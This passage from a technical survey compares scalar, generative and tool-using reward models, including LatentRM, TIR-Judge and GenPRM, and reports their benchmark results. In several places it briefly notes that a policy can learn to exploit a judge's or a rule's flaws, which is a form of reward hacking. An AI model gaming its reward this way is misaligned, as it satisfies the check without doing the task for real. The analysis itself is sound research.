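CLoud's lead over the scalar model is only 1.2 points here, compared with 5.8 in its original experiment at the same size. The starting models may explain some of the difference, because Ankner and colleagues used a base model and Yu and colleagues used one already trained to follow instructions. Critic-RM's larger lead suggests that choosing which critiques to use matters more than simply having them. Without the filter on pairs, Critic-RM did poorly, particularly on difficult chat questions. The filter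 may help partly by removing wrong labels, which would have little to do with critiques.

Yu and colleagues also found that critiques made the scorer less dependent on formatting. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, people wrote most of the right solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, all of which end with the marker "# Answer". When the team gave both kinds the same ending, the scalar model's accuracy fell from 80.3 to 76.9, while that of the two versions of Critic-RM fell by 0.7 and 0.4 points.

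This flaw in the benchmark may also explain how CLoud ranked the −1 answer correctly. Its critique treated the mathematics as correct but criticized the "# Answer" at the end.

A numerical scorer can also grade the reasoning itself. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), which mainly concerns when a model should reason at all, trains a small scorer to give each chain of reasoning a quality score from 0 to 1, because counting votes is too coarse. For an error $e$ between the predicted and reference quality, part of the loss is

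$$\ell(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 & |e| < \delta \\ \delta|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For large errors, this loss grows in proportion to the error instead of its square, so a few badly wrong reference scores affect training less. A second term trains the scorer to rank better reasoning above worse. However, people or a stronger model must supply the reference scores, which brings back the dependence that Yu and colleagues had removed.

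### The critique as a latent variable

A critique can agree with the label without helping the scorer. In July 2026, researchers at Peking University and Tencent introduced LatentRM, which trains the critic directly on how much its critiques help. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* treats the critique as a *latent variable*, an unobserved step between the input and the known label.

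Let $x$ be a prompt with several candidate responses, $z$ a critique of them, and $y$ their correct ranking. A writer with parameters $\theta$ samples critiques from $p_\theta(z \mid x)$. A scorer with parameters $\varphi$ reads a critique and gives the correct ranking a probability $p_\varphi(y \mid x, z)$. The probability that the whole system gives the correct ranking is an average over critiques, and its logarithm has a lower bound:

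$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[p_\varphi(y \mid x, z)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p_\varphi(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* trains on the left side. LatentRM maximizes the right side, which penalizes bad critiques more heavily.

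The usual way to train a latent-variable model adds a third network, $q(z \mid x, y)$, which proposes critiques after seeing the correct ranking. The general bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p_\varphi(y \mid x, z)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y)\,\|\,p_\theta(z \mid x)\big)$$

where the KL term measures how far the proposals stray from what the writer would produce unaided. LatentRM uses the writer itself as $q$, so the KL term is zero and the simpler bound remains. This avoids the cost of another language model. It also avoids critiques that merely justify a known answer, a problem that DeepSeek's team saw when it showed its judge the label.

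Yu and colleagues had already treated critiques as latent variables and derived a similar bound. But they replaced the ideal distribution of critiques with a fixed set of filtered ones, which their model learned to imitate. LatentRM's writer instead produces new critiques throughout training and learns from their effect on the scorer.

### Training the writer and the scorer together

The writer and scorer start as two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The writer sets out criteria, evaluates each response by them, and gives each a score from 0.0 to 10.0. The scorer then reads the whole text and computes its own score for each response from the network's internal state just before the written score. Its score therefore draws on the analysis but not on the written score for that response.

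The scorer turns its scores into the probability of a ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. If $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_k$ are the scores of the responses in ranked order, from best to worst, the probability of that ranking is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_k}} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_k}} \times \dots \times \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_k}}$$

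The first factor is the probability of choosing the best response from the full list, the second is the probability of choosing the next best from those left, and so on. If three responses, from best to worst, score 2, 1 and 0, the factors are 0.67, 0.73 and 1, so the correct ranking has a probability of 0.49. With two responses, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

Supervised training raises the scorer's log-probability of the correct ranking given each critique. The writer can't be trained this way because its critiques are sampled text, so LatentRM trains it with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. Each critique's reward is the scorer's log-probability of the correct ranking given that critique. Its advantage is this reward minus the group's average, as in GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation.

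LatentRM samples eight critiques per prompt, but this example uses four for simplicity. Suppose the scorer's probability for the correct ranking is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 after reading each critique in turn. The critiques' advantages are then +0.51, +0.39, +0.10 and −1.00. With two responses to rank, a right-or-wrong reward would treat the first three critiques alike. A critique in the wrong format gets an advantage 1 lower than that of the worst valid critique.

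The writer and scorer are trained together from the start, with no separate warm-up for the scorer. The reward does not require the written scores to be right, or even the critique to make sense to a person. The scorer often ranked the best response above the worst when the written scores reversed them. The paper attributes this to the writer being free to focus on informative analysis. The scorer also sees the responses, so it may rank some of them correctly without the critique.

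### One small model, four ways of scoring

The LatentRM team compared four kinds of reward model, all trained from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 43,000 examples. The scalar model reads one response at a time. The generative judge reads all the candidates and writes scores, and reinforcement learning rewards it for ranking them correctly. The multitask model has a writer and a scorer, like LatentRM, but its writer gets the same kind of reward as the generative judge, based on its written scores, and its scorer is trained separately on the writer's critiques.

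The first column of results gives Kendall's tau on held-out examples from the training datasets. Tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The other two columns give accuracy on benchmarks outside the training data.

| Reward model | Kendall's tau | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
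| Generative, before reinforcement learning | 0.497 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Generative, after reinforcement learning | 0.588 | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Multitask | 0.706 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8 | 72.1 |

The results support adding a numerical scorer to a judge that reasons. The multitask model beat the generative judge by 0.118 in tau and 7.9 points on PPE Correctness, even though the critique writers in both systems were trained on the same reward and were given the same candidates. Part of that lead may come from the scorer being a second 4-billion-parameter network.

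The evidence for LatentRM's own contribution, the end-to-end objective, is much weaker. LatentRM beat the multitask model by 0.006 in tau, 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 points on PPE Correctness. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small could easily be chance. The paper also mentions a penalty for drifting from the starting model only for the baselines, so the objective may not be the only difference between the models.

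The comparison with the scalar model doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques, because the hybrid models were also given all the candidates side by side, which makes small differences easier to detect. Separating the two advantages would require a scalar model given the whole list without a critique, and the experiment doesn't include one. The scalar model also had the highest tau on safety (0.929, against 0.850 for LatentRM) and the highest accuracy on PPE's instruction-following questions (64.1, against 55.4).

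The generative judge is also a weak baseline, because reinforcement learning lowered its PPE Correctness score from 67.2 to 64.0, with losses in all five subjects. LatentRM leads the trained judge by 8.1 points but the untrained judge by only 4.9. RM-R1 and J1 improved with reinforcement learning, so a better-trained generative judge might have come closer to LatentRM. But the multitask writer had the same reward, and its critiques still supported a score of 71.9. Reinforcement learning may therefore have harmed the judge's written scores more than its reasoning.

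LatentRM slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter J1 on both benchmarks, which is impressive for two networks of 4 billion parameters each. But the paper's table of outside models doesn't include Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model whose 8-billion-parameter Llama version scores 10 points higher than LatentRM on RM-Bench and 11 points higher on PPE Correctness. Skywork-Reward-V2 had far more training pairs, so LatentRM may well make better use of limited data, but it hasn't matched the best scalar model on these tests.

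### LatentRM as a training reward

Finer scores should be most useful in reinforcement learning, where ties and noise in the reward make training less efficient. The LatentRM team used each reward model to train another copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps of GRPO, with four responses per prompt. Qwen3.7-plus then compared the resulting policies on 1,000 test prompts, and the team corrected for its bias toward longer answers.

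| Opponent of the LatentRM-trained policy | LatentRM's win rate |
|---|---|
| The policy before training | 56.9% |
| Policy trained with the scalar model | 58.5% |
| Policy trained with the generative judge | 51.5% |
| Policy trained with the multitask model | 52.0% |

The LatentRM-trained policy clearly beat the untrained and scalar-trained policies while giving the shortest answers of any trained policy, averaging 1,289 tokens. The other two results are close to a draw. With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and differences between training runs add further uncertainty. On safety and adversarial prompts, the LatentRM-trained policy did worse than the multitask policy. The paper suggests that training favored general chat and mathematics, which made up 70 percent of the data.

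The most awkward result for the hybrid view is that the generative judge trained almost as good a policy as the hybrid did, despite being far behind in tau and PPE accuracy. One possible reason is that the judge was told to give scores to one decimal place with no ties, such as 7.9 and 8.1, which would remove much of the coarseness that a numerical head is meant to fix.

*RRC* claims instead that scalar rewards themselves limit how good a policy can become, and argues theoretically that rewards built from a generative judge's rankings relax this limit. LatentRM still outputs a scalar in the end, so the objection may apply to it too. Its experiments test the generative judge's written scores as a reward, but not its rankings.

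## The case for giving the judge reference answers and tools

A judge can reason at length and still go wrong because it lacks a fact or makes a calculation error. For example, a critique from CLoud accepted −1 as the answer when the correct answer was −2. Checking against a reference answer would have caught the mistake. Some researchers therefore focus less on improving the judge's reasoning and more on giving it information to check against, such as reference answers, search results or program output.

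A reference answer can help when training a judge or when using it. In *Generative Verifiers*, Gemini had a reference solution while writing the training rationales, but the finished verifier had to judge new problems without one. A judge can instead receive a reference every time it judges, but only if someone has already written one. Otherwise, the judge can call tools to collect evidence.

### Judging against a reference answer

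Developers who train a policy on mathematics often have a program compare its final answer with a reference. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, works well when the answer is a single number. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 60.3 percent of the mathematics problems in its exam data had answers that simple, and the share across many subjects was 45.4 percent. The other references were phrases, explanations or answers to several sub-questions, and those in the paper's school mathematics tests averaged 34 to 54 words.

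The team, from Tencent and Soochow University, had a language model make the comparison. The model reads the question, the last line of the response and the reference, and outputs 1 for a match or 0 otherwise, without explaining itself. A yes-or-no reward uses this verdict directly. A *soft reward* uses the model's confidence:

$$r = \begin{cases} p(1) & \text{if the verdict is 1} \\ 1 - p(0) & \text{if the verdict is 0} \end{cases}$$

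If the model gives 1 a probability of 0.7 and 0 a probability of 0.3, the reward is 0.7 whichever verdict it outputs. This is nearly the same score as the probability of "Yes" in *Generative Verifiers*, except that the judge is now given the reference answer.

Comparing two answers is much easier than finding the first mistake in a solution, and different judges mostly agree on the result. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, above 0.86 out of a maximum of 1 on both kinds of question. This comparison also suits a small judge. Su and colleagues collected 160,000 verdicts from the 72-billion-parameter model while a policy was training, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge to imitate them.

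The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter policy after training with REINFORCE on each kind of reward.

| Source of the reward | School mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Rule, yes or no | 57.2 | 24.2 |
| Rule, word overlap | 41.7 | 20.3 |
| 72B judge, yes or no | 62.7 | 26.6 |
| 72B judge, soft | 62.3 | 30.3 |
| 7B judge, yes or no | 62.5 | 27.3 |
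| 7B judge, soft | 62.2 | 31.2 |

The judges beat the yes-or-no rule with all three reinforcement learning algorithms the team tried. The case for soft rewards is weaker. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, soft rewards added 3.9 points on college subjects under REINFORCE, 1.9 under a second algorithm, and nothing under the third.

The gap between judge and rule widened with more training data. With 100,000 examples, the policy trained on the small judge's verdicts reached 65.0 in mathematics and 35.0 in college subjects. The policy trained on the rule peaked at 63.1 in mathematics and then fell to 51.7, and in college subjects it dropped from 26.2 to 16.9. The rule only checks whether the reference text appears in the answer, so it rejects correct paraphrases and accepts wrong answers that contain the reference text. Longer training probably let the policy adapt more to those flaws.

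These results somewhat overstate how good the judges are. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the final tests, and it had also either supplied the rewards or been used to train the small judge. Its agreement with GPT-4o is reassuring, but two models can make the same mistakes. The rule that the judges were compared with was also crude.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company StepFun, compares model-based verifiers with a better rule, a program called math-verify built to check mathematical answers. In 450 steps of reinforcement learning on science and mathematics problems, the model-based verifiers beat math-verify by an average of 2.0 percent. This is a more believable estimate of how much a judge improves on a decent rule. Better matching may not explain the whole gain, because StepFun also prompts the verifier to check each reasoning step and reject correct answers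 reached through faulty reasoning.

Su and colleagues' judge did all this without writing any reasoning, and they leave open how much a rationale would add. A judge that has a reference answer may have little left to work out. In Zheng and colleagues' mathematics trials, a reference solution helped GPT-4 more than step-by-step reasoning did.

### Missing, narrow and wrong references

Many requests, such as one for a letter of condolence, have no correct answer to use as a reference. For these prompts, StepFun has a reasoning judge compare each response with a fixed reference response. Like the anchors in *RRC*, this response serves as a standard to beat rather than as the correct answer.

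A reference can also be too narrow. Su and colleagues built their college questions by deleting the wrong options from multiple-choice exams. Suppose a question asked which of four events can cause inflation, and the key says "growth in the money supply". Without the options, "a jump in energy prices" is also a good answer, but a judge told to look for a match will reject it. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes the training of a search agent, reduces the problem for lists and descriptions by having its judge give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. This helps with incomplete answers, but not with a valid answer that the reference leaves out.

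Wrong references do more damage. Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a question. Six are correct, and two repeat an error in the reference. The judge rewards only the two wrong answers, so GRPO makes the error more likely and the correct answers less likely. A smarter judge doesn't help if it is told to treat the reference as true. Even with a perfect reference, a judge may accept a response that contains no real answer, and a policy can learn to exploit this during training.

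### One judgment with a code interpreter

Tools are useful for prompts that have no reference answer. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called TIR-Judge to write and run Python code. In one of their examples, a user asks for a letter to a friend that is entirely in capitals and contains the letter O at least 40 times.

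Qwen3-8B, judging by reasoning alone, counts the O's line by line. For response A it adds up 13 subtotals and gets 23, although they sum to 26. It counts 20 in response B, concludes that both responses fail, and then prefers B for having more O's.

TIR-Judge handles the same pair in four steps:

1. It lists what it needs to check, the capitals and the number of O's.
2. It writes a short program that counts the O's in each response and compares each response with an all-capitals copy of itself.
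3. An interpreter runs the program and adds the output to the judge's text. Response A has 58 O's and is all in capitals. Response B has 60 but contains some lowercase letters.
4. The judge reads this output and chooses A.

The judge can use a calculator or a search engine in the same loop. It writes an expression or a query instead of a program, and the result comes back as text that it can use in the rest of its reasoning.

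### Early tool-using judges

*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) introduced Themis, an early hybrid reward model. Themis decides whether to call a tool, processes any result and writes a rationale before computing its score. Its seven tools included a calculator, a translator, a weather service and Google search.

Themis averaged 93.3 percent on the team's test set, compared with 75.6 for a scalar model built on the same 7-billion-parameter base. But the team designed the test questions around the tools. A model can't know the weather in New York on a given day without looking it up, so a large gain on such questions is expected. On 150 pairs from an ordinary preference dataset, Themis scored 55.0 percent without further training, which is close to chance.

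Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, left the scalar model as it was and added checks to its score:

$$r(x, y) = \lambda \, r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i \, a_i(x, y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the scalar score, $a_i$ is the result of check $i$, and $A_x$ is the set of checks that a language model, the *router*, selects for the prompt. The team set all the weights to 1. One check covers instructions such as length limits. A model extracts each requirement and writes a program to test it, and the check's score is the share of requirements that the response meets. The other check covers facts, but only claims on which two responses differ, to save searches.

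With GPT-4o mini running the checks, the system averaged 72.5 percent on three tests of factual accuracy and instruction following, against 56.5 percent for the scalar model alone. The checking procedure mattered more than simply adding a second model's judgment. Replacing the instruction check with a direct score from GPT-4o mini lowered accuracy on the instruction test from 75.5 to 60.4 percent. A better router would also help, since always choosing the appropriate check raised accuracy on that test to 77.5 percent.

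By default, the factual check takes its evidence from the language model's own memory. When Peng and colleagues connected it to Google search, the overall average fell from 72.5 to 70.3, and accuracy on JudgeBench's knowledge questions fell from 68.2 to 60.7. They suspect that the search results contained irrelevant material. Much of the improvement on facts must therefore have come from more careful comparison rather than new information.

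Search was also the least reliable tool in Themis. When Li and colleagues trained one model on all the tools, it scored 64.9 on the search questions, below the scalar model's 72.4. A version trained on search alone beat its scalar counterpart, 76.1 to 65.1. The weak result with all the tools is a problem for the view that judges are limited by what they know, because search should supply missing knowledge. But these judges used small or old models, and StepFun's report shows that newer models are much better at searching. Step 3.5 Flash answered 1.5 percent of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, from memory and 51.6 percent with search tools. A judge built on such a model might benefit much more from search.

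### Training a judge to use its tools

An interpreter isn't much use to a judge that doesn't know when to run code or what to test. Xu and colleagues taught TIR-Judge both by reinforcement learning, with a variant of GRPO and 26,000 labeled examples. The reward is

$$R = R_c \times \big(0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\big)$$

where $R_c$ is 1 for a correct verdict, $R_t$ is 1 if all the code runs without errors in at most three calls, and $R_f$ is 1 if the output has the right format. A correct verdict with working code earns 1, a correct verdict with broken code earns 0.1, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. On safety and general chat prompts, the judge gets the full reward only if it uses no tools, which discourages it from writing pointless programs.

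One version started by imitating 10,000 judgments by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, was trained without a teacher model. After each round of reinforcement learning, the team kept the model's correct judgments, favoring those with the least text or the fewest tool calls, fine-tuned the original model on them and repeated the process. The two versions performed about equally well.

The table shows pairwise accuracy on the five parts of PPE Correctness for three judges based on Qwen3-8B.

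| Part of the test | No tools | Tools, untrained | TIR-Judge-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 73.8 | 72.0 | 76.6 |
| Mathematics | 80.2 | 85.2 | 94.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 57.3 | 56.0 | 58.5 |
| Coding | 57.8 | 54.3 | 68.8 |
| Instruction following | 58.4 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Average | 65.5 | 65.7 | 75.7 |

Giving the untrained model an interpreter made almost no difference on average, though it lowered the model's average from 61.1 to 56.7 when the model scored responses one at a time.

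Training brought large gains on questions that a program can check, but small ones on questions that depend on factual knowledge, which a code interpreter doesn't supply. The same pattern appears on RewardBench 2, where TIR-Judge-Zero beat Claude Opus 4, a much larger model, in mathematics (84.1 to 74.9) but scored far lower on factuality (64.8 to 82.7).

The table can't show how much of the improvement came from the tools, because the last column also reflects training as a judge. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues repeated the training with code execution switched off. The version with tools was more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only version was slightly better on chat and safety.

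TIR-Judge-Zero matched the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 on PPE Correctness with a quarter as many parameters. It scored well below the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which reached 83.4 but was trained on about a thousand times as many pairs.

### Code for every step

GenPRM applies the same idea to individual steps of a mathematical solution. For each step, it writes an analysis and then a Python script to test it. After reading the script's output, it answers "Yes" or "No". It computes and averages its scores as in *Generative Verifiers*.

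Its labels come from a measure of progress. A model completes the solution many times from just before a step and from just after it, and a program compares the success rates:

$$P_t = \frac{\text{success rate after step } t}{\text{success rate before step } t}$$

A step counts as correct if $P_t$, the success rate of attempts continued from after the step divided by the rate from before it, is at least 0.8. If half of the attempts succeed from before a step and only 30 percent succeed from after it, the ratio is 0.6 and the step counts as wrong. An older method would have accepted the step because some attempts still succeeded. The new labels raised GenPRM's F1 score on ProcessBench from 73.2 to 75.2.

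*GenPRM* also reports what each part of the method contributes. These F1 scores are for the 7-billion-parameter model. The versions that reason or write code use eight votes.

| What the verifier does before its verdict | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Writes and runs code, trained on code alone | 69.6 |
| Writes an analysis, trained on both | 79.3 |
| Writes an analysis and code but doesn't run the code | 79.9 |
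| Writes an analysis and code, and runs the code | 80.5 |

Written reasoning produced nearly all of the improvement. Running the code added only 0.6 points over just writing it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that thinking alone is the bottleneck. The most likely explanation is that many mistakes in these solutions are conceptual, and a program that repeats a conceptual mistake will compute the wrong answer even if it runs correctly. Counting letters is different because only the execution is hard.

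### Programs that test the wrong thing

Training lowered the rate of syntax errors in TIR-Judge's code from 4.95 percent to 1.20 percent. But code that runs can still test the wrong thing. In the letter example, TIR-Judge's program counts only capital O's. This did no harm because response B had already failed for using lowercase letters, but without the rule about capitals, the same code could have undercounted. Peng and colleagues' system sends error messages back to the model so it can repair its programs, which fixes crashes but not misunderstandings. Reinforcement learning should do better, since a bad test often leads to a wrong verdict, which earns no reward.

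Even carefully built tests let some errors through. For a programming benchmark, StepFun wrote test cases based on common mistakes and on submissions that other contestants had broken. The tests passed every correct program in a validation sample but caught only 92.45 percent of the incorrect ones. A judge that relied on these tests alone would accept about one in 13 incorrect programs.

### Delay

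Tools don't have to make a judge slower. Xu and colleagues found that TIR-Judge took no longer than the text-only reasoning judges they compared it with, because its training favored short judgments and a short program can replace a page of written-out counting. A web search is harder to speed up, since the judge has to wait for an outside service and then read the results.

During reinforcement learning, any delay in judging applies to every response the policy writes. *Rufus-Air* used Qwen3-32B as its training judge because the judge had to score 512 attempts at each step, and saved a stronger judge for the final evaluation. The training judge only had to compare answers with a reference. A judge that searched the web for every attempt would have had far more work to do.

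## Does reasoning improve accuracy on unfamiliar data?

Reward models often have to score responses unlike any in their training data, especially in reinforcement learning, where the policy's writing keeps changing. Many researchers think rationales help here, because a judge that works through a response can draw on general knowledge and should be swayed less by length or formatting. In their survey, Pan and colleagues treat it as settled that generative reward models generalize better to unfamiliar data. But reasoning judges also tend to be newer, with better base models, data and teachers, and these could explain their results. The survey by Liu and colleagues has evidence for both views. They rate generative models as usually better on unfamiliar data, but also find that a prompted judge's accuracy closely follows how well its base model reasons.

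### Where the claim comes from

In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), Mahan, Phung and colleagues trained several judges, all from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested each judge on held-out pairs from its own training set and on RewardBench, which served as the unfamiliar data.

The team trained its reasoning judge without a teacher model. The judge wrote several rationales for each pair of responses, and DPO made rationales with correct verdicts more likely and those with wrong verdicts less likely. Another generative judge learned to name the better response without writing a rationale first. The team trained one set of judges on 61,000 pairs about general instructions and another on pairs about mathematics, code and logic.

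| Judge | Chat training: held-out pairs | Chat training: RewardBench | Reasoning training: held-out pairs | Reasoning training: RewardBench reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted to reason | 67.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 76.6 |
| Scalar | 73–74 | below 78.9 | about 94 | below 50 |
| Generative, no reasoning | 73–74 | 78.9 | about 94 | 70.8 |
| Generative, with reasoning | 73.9 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 |

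After chat training, the reasoning judge led the generative judge that didn't reason by only 3 points on RewardBench. Its scores are majority votes over 32 rationales, and voting added 3.8 points, so it might not have led at all with a single rationale. The lead also came almost entirely from safety questions. Llama's original safety training may have helped there, since the judges that reasoned did better on safety in general.

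The result is much stronger after reasoning training. The judges that didn't reason were better on familiar pairs but fell below the untrained model on RewardBench. There, the reasoning judge beat the one without reasoning by 16.4 points, far more than voting can explain. About 6 of those points come from the other judge's drop below the untrained model, so part of the benefit of reasoning was avoiding that drop.

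Not every kind of reasoning had this benefit. When Mahan and colleagues trained a judge to imitate rationales from a model that had seen the correct answers, it did as well as the DPO judge on familiar pairs but worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. A judge trained on GPT-4's rationales scored 69.6 on RewardBench, compared with 77.3 for one trained on its own. Mahan and colleagues suggest that a judge can learn to copy another model's reasoning on familiar prompts but reverts to its own on new ones. Consistent with this, two more rounds of training on its own rationales raised the GPT-4-trained judge's score to 78.3. But a judge first trained on rationales from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 77.1 to 63.4 over the same two rounds, which doesn't fit their explanation.

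### The same model with thinking on and off

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that users can turn on or off, so the same model can be tested as a judge with and without reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) did this on RewardBench with three small models, showing every pair in both orders. Averaged over RewardBench's four categories, thinking raised accuracy from 51.9 to 62.0 percent at 0.6 billion parameters, from 67.6 to 77.9 at 1.7 billion, and from 79.1 to 89.7 at 4 billion. The smallest model still scored below 50 percent on difficult chat and safety questions, so reasoning can't make up for a model that is too weak to judge. Giving the largest model a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with thinking off, raised its accuracy by about 6 points, compared with about 10 from thinking.

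Jayarao and colleagues also measured how often the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict when they changed something that shouldn't matter.

| Change | Consistency without thinking | Consistency with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the responses | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Adding that 90 percent of people prefer one assistant | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Naming an assistant as, for example, ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
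| Giving an assistant a demographic identity | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about volunteering at an animal shelter | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Making the worse response longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

The average rose from 85 to 91 percent. This is good evidence that reasoning makes a prompted judge harder to distract, but the gain partly reflects the judge's higher accuracy, since irrelevant details are less likely to change a verdict when the judge can clearly tell which response is better. On difficult chat questions, however, naming the assistants changed the judge's verdict slightly more often with thinking on.

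The experiment provides less evidence about unfamiliar data, because these models were not trained as judges and so had no preference training set for the test to differ from. The closest thing to a test of generalization was a version of RewardBench in 23 languages, where thinking raised the average from 75.6 to 84.5. That gain is a little smaller than in English, and Qwen3 had presumably seen these languages in training. A prompted model with thinking turned off is also a weak baseline because, unlike a scalar model, it has not been trained to judge in a single pass.

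### Branch-and-rethink

Jiao and colleagues argue that ordinary reasoning judges spread their attention over too many criteria. When they examined judgments of code by the 32-billion-parameter RRM, only about a quarter of the text concerned whether the code worked. Their own branch-and-rethink judge works in two turns:

1. It chooses one to three criteria from a fixed list, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems in each response.
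2. It rereads both responses with those notes and names the better one. The instructions tell it what to put first, such as correctness before clarity on factual tasks.

The judge was trained with GRPO, with a reward of 0 for a correct verdict, −10 for a wrong one, and −100 for output in the wrong format. Both turns receive a reward based on the final verdict. Without the format penalty, the judge learned to answer without reasoning.

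Removing the second turn lowered the 14-billion-parameter judge's score on RMB by 3.7 points, and adding a third or fourth turn also made it less accurate. Combining both turns into one lowered the score less. At 8 billion parameters, the one-turn version averaged 81.6 over three benchmarks, compared with 82.6 for the full method. Most of the judge's lead over earlier models must therefore come from something other than the second turn.

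These are some of the results in the paper's main table:

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | Scalar | 82.8 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Reasoning | 75.2 | 64.7 | 53.1 |
| Branch-and-rethink, 8B | Reasoning | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 |
| Branch-and-rethink, 14B | Reasoning | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 |

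The 70-billion-parameter scalar model leads on RewardBench but scores 15 points below the larger branch-and-rethink judge on RM-Bench, which tests for subtler errors. The scalar model appears to have learned surface features of RewardBench that don't help on RM-Bench. Jiao and colleagues conclude that scalar models have plateaued on tasks that need reasoning.

The Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model, has the same base model as the 8-billion-parameter branch-and-rethink judge and scores 82.6 on RM-Bench, 2.4 points below the judge. It beats the judge on RewardBench (93.7 to 91.0) and by more than 9 points on RMB. These results show that scalar models can do better than the 15-point gap suggests. They don't show which method is better with equal data, because Skywork-Reward-V2 had far more training pairs.

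Jiao and colleagues also conclude from the weak results of small judges like JudgeLRM-7B that reasoning helps only above 14 billion parameters. Their own 8-billion-parameter judge is a counterexample. JudgeLRM-7B's weak results may be due to its training. In *JudgeLRM* (2025), its developers trained it only by reinforcement learning on a single dataset and measured success by agreement with a teacher model. The 7-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* scored 82.2 on RewardBench, 7 points higher than JudgeLRM-7B.

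### What else differs between the models

Tables like this one mix the effect of reasoning with at least four other differences.

The most obvious difference is the base model. INF-ORM is built on Llama 3.1, from 2024, and the branch-and-rethink judges on Qwen3, from 2025. This difference can be hard to avoid. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained its scalar models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct but couldn't get a generative judge to work from the same model, so it used a related 49-billion-parameter model that already had extra training in reasoning. Comparing the two kinds of judge would therefore also compare their base models.

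Some judges also learn from a stronger model's rationales, which can pass on that model's knowledge as well as its habit of reasoning. Mahan and colleagues' results suggest that training on these rationales can lower accuracy on new data, so it doesn't always make a reasoning judge look better.

Many reasoning judges also see two responses side by side, which makes errors easier to notice, while a scalar model scores each one alone.

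Leaked test data is the hardest problem to rule out. RewardBench's questions and answers have been public since 2024, so newer base models may have been pretrained on them. Leakage wouldn't necessarily favor reasoning, since a scalar model could also benefit if its base model was trained on the preferred answers. The "# Answer" marker in RewardBench's mathematics questions causes a related problem, because a model can learn to rely on the marker from similar training data without being trained on the test.

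Reported scores for the same model also vary between papers. Jiao and colleagues, who took many of their scores from other publications, list INF-ORM at 70.9 on RM-Bench and DeepSeek-GRM at 86.0 on RewardBench. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* lists the same models at 73.8 and 88.5 on those benchmarks, so differences of two or three points between models from different papers mean little. Xu and colleagues show some of the other differences between judges by marking each one's training-set size, whether it learned from a teacher, and whether it judges responses alone or in pairs.

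### Comparisons with the same model and data

Several studies remove most of these differences by comparing a judge that reasons with one that doesn't, using the same base model and preference labels for both and showing both the responses in pairs. The table below gives RewardBench scores, and its third column gives the number of labeled pairs used to train both judges. None of the judges in the table learned to judge from a teacher's rationales.

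| Study | Base model | Training pairs | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 10.6 |
| *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* | Qwen3-8B | 20,000 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 4.4 |
| Mahan and colleagues, chat training | Llama-3.1-8B | 61,000 | 78.9 | 81.9 | 3.0 |
| *Reward Reasoning Model* | R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 420,000 | 90.4 | 91.2 | 0.8 |

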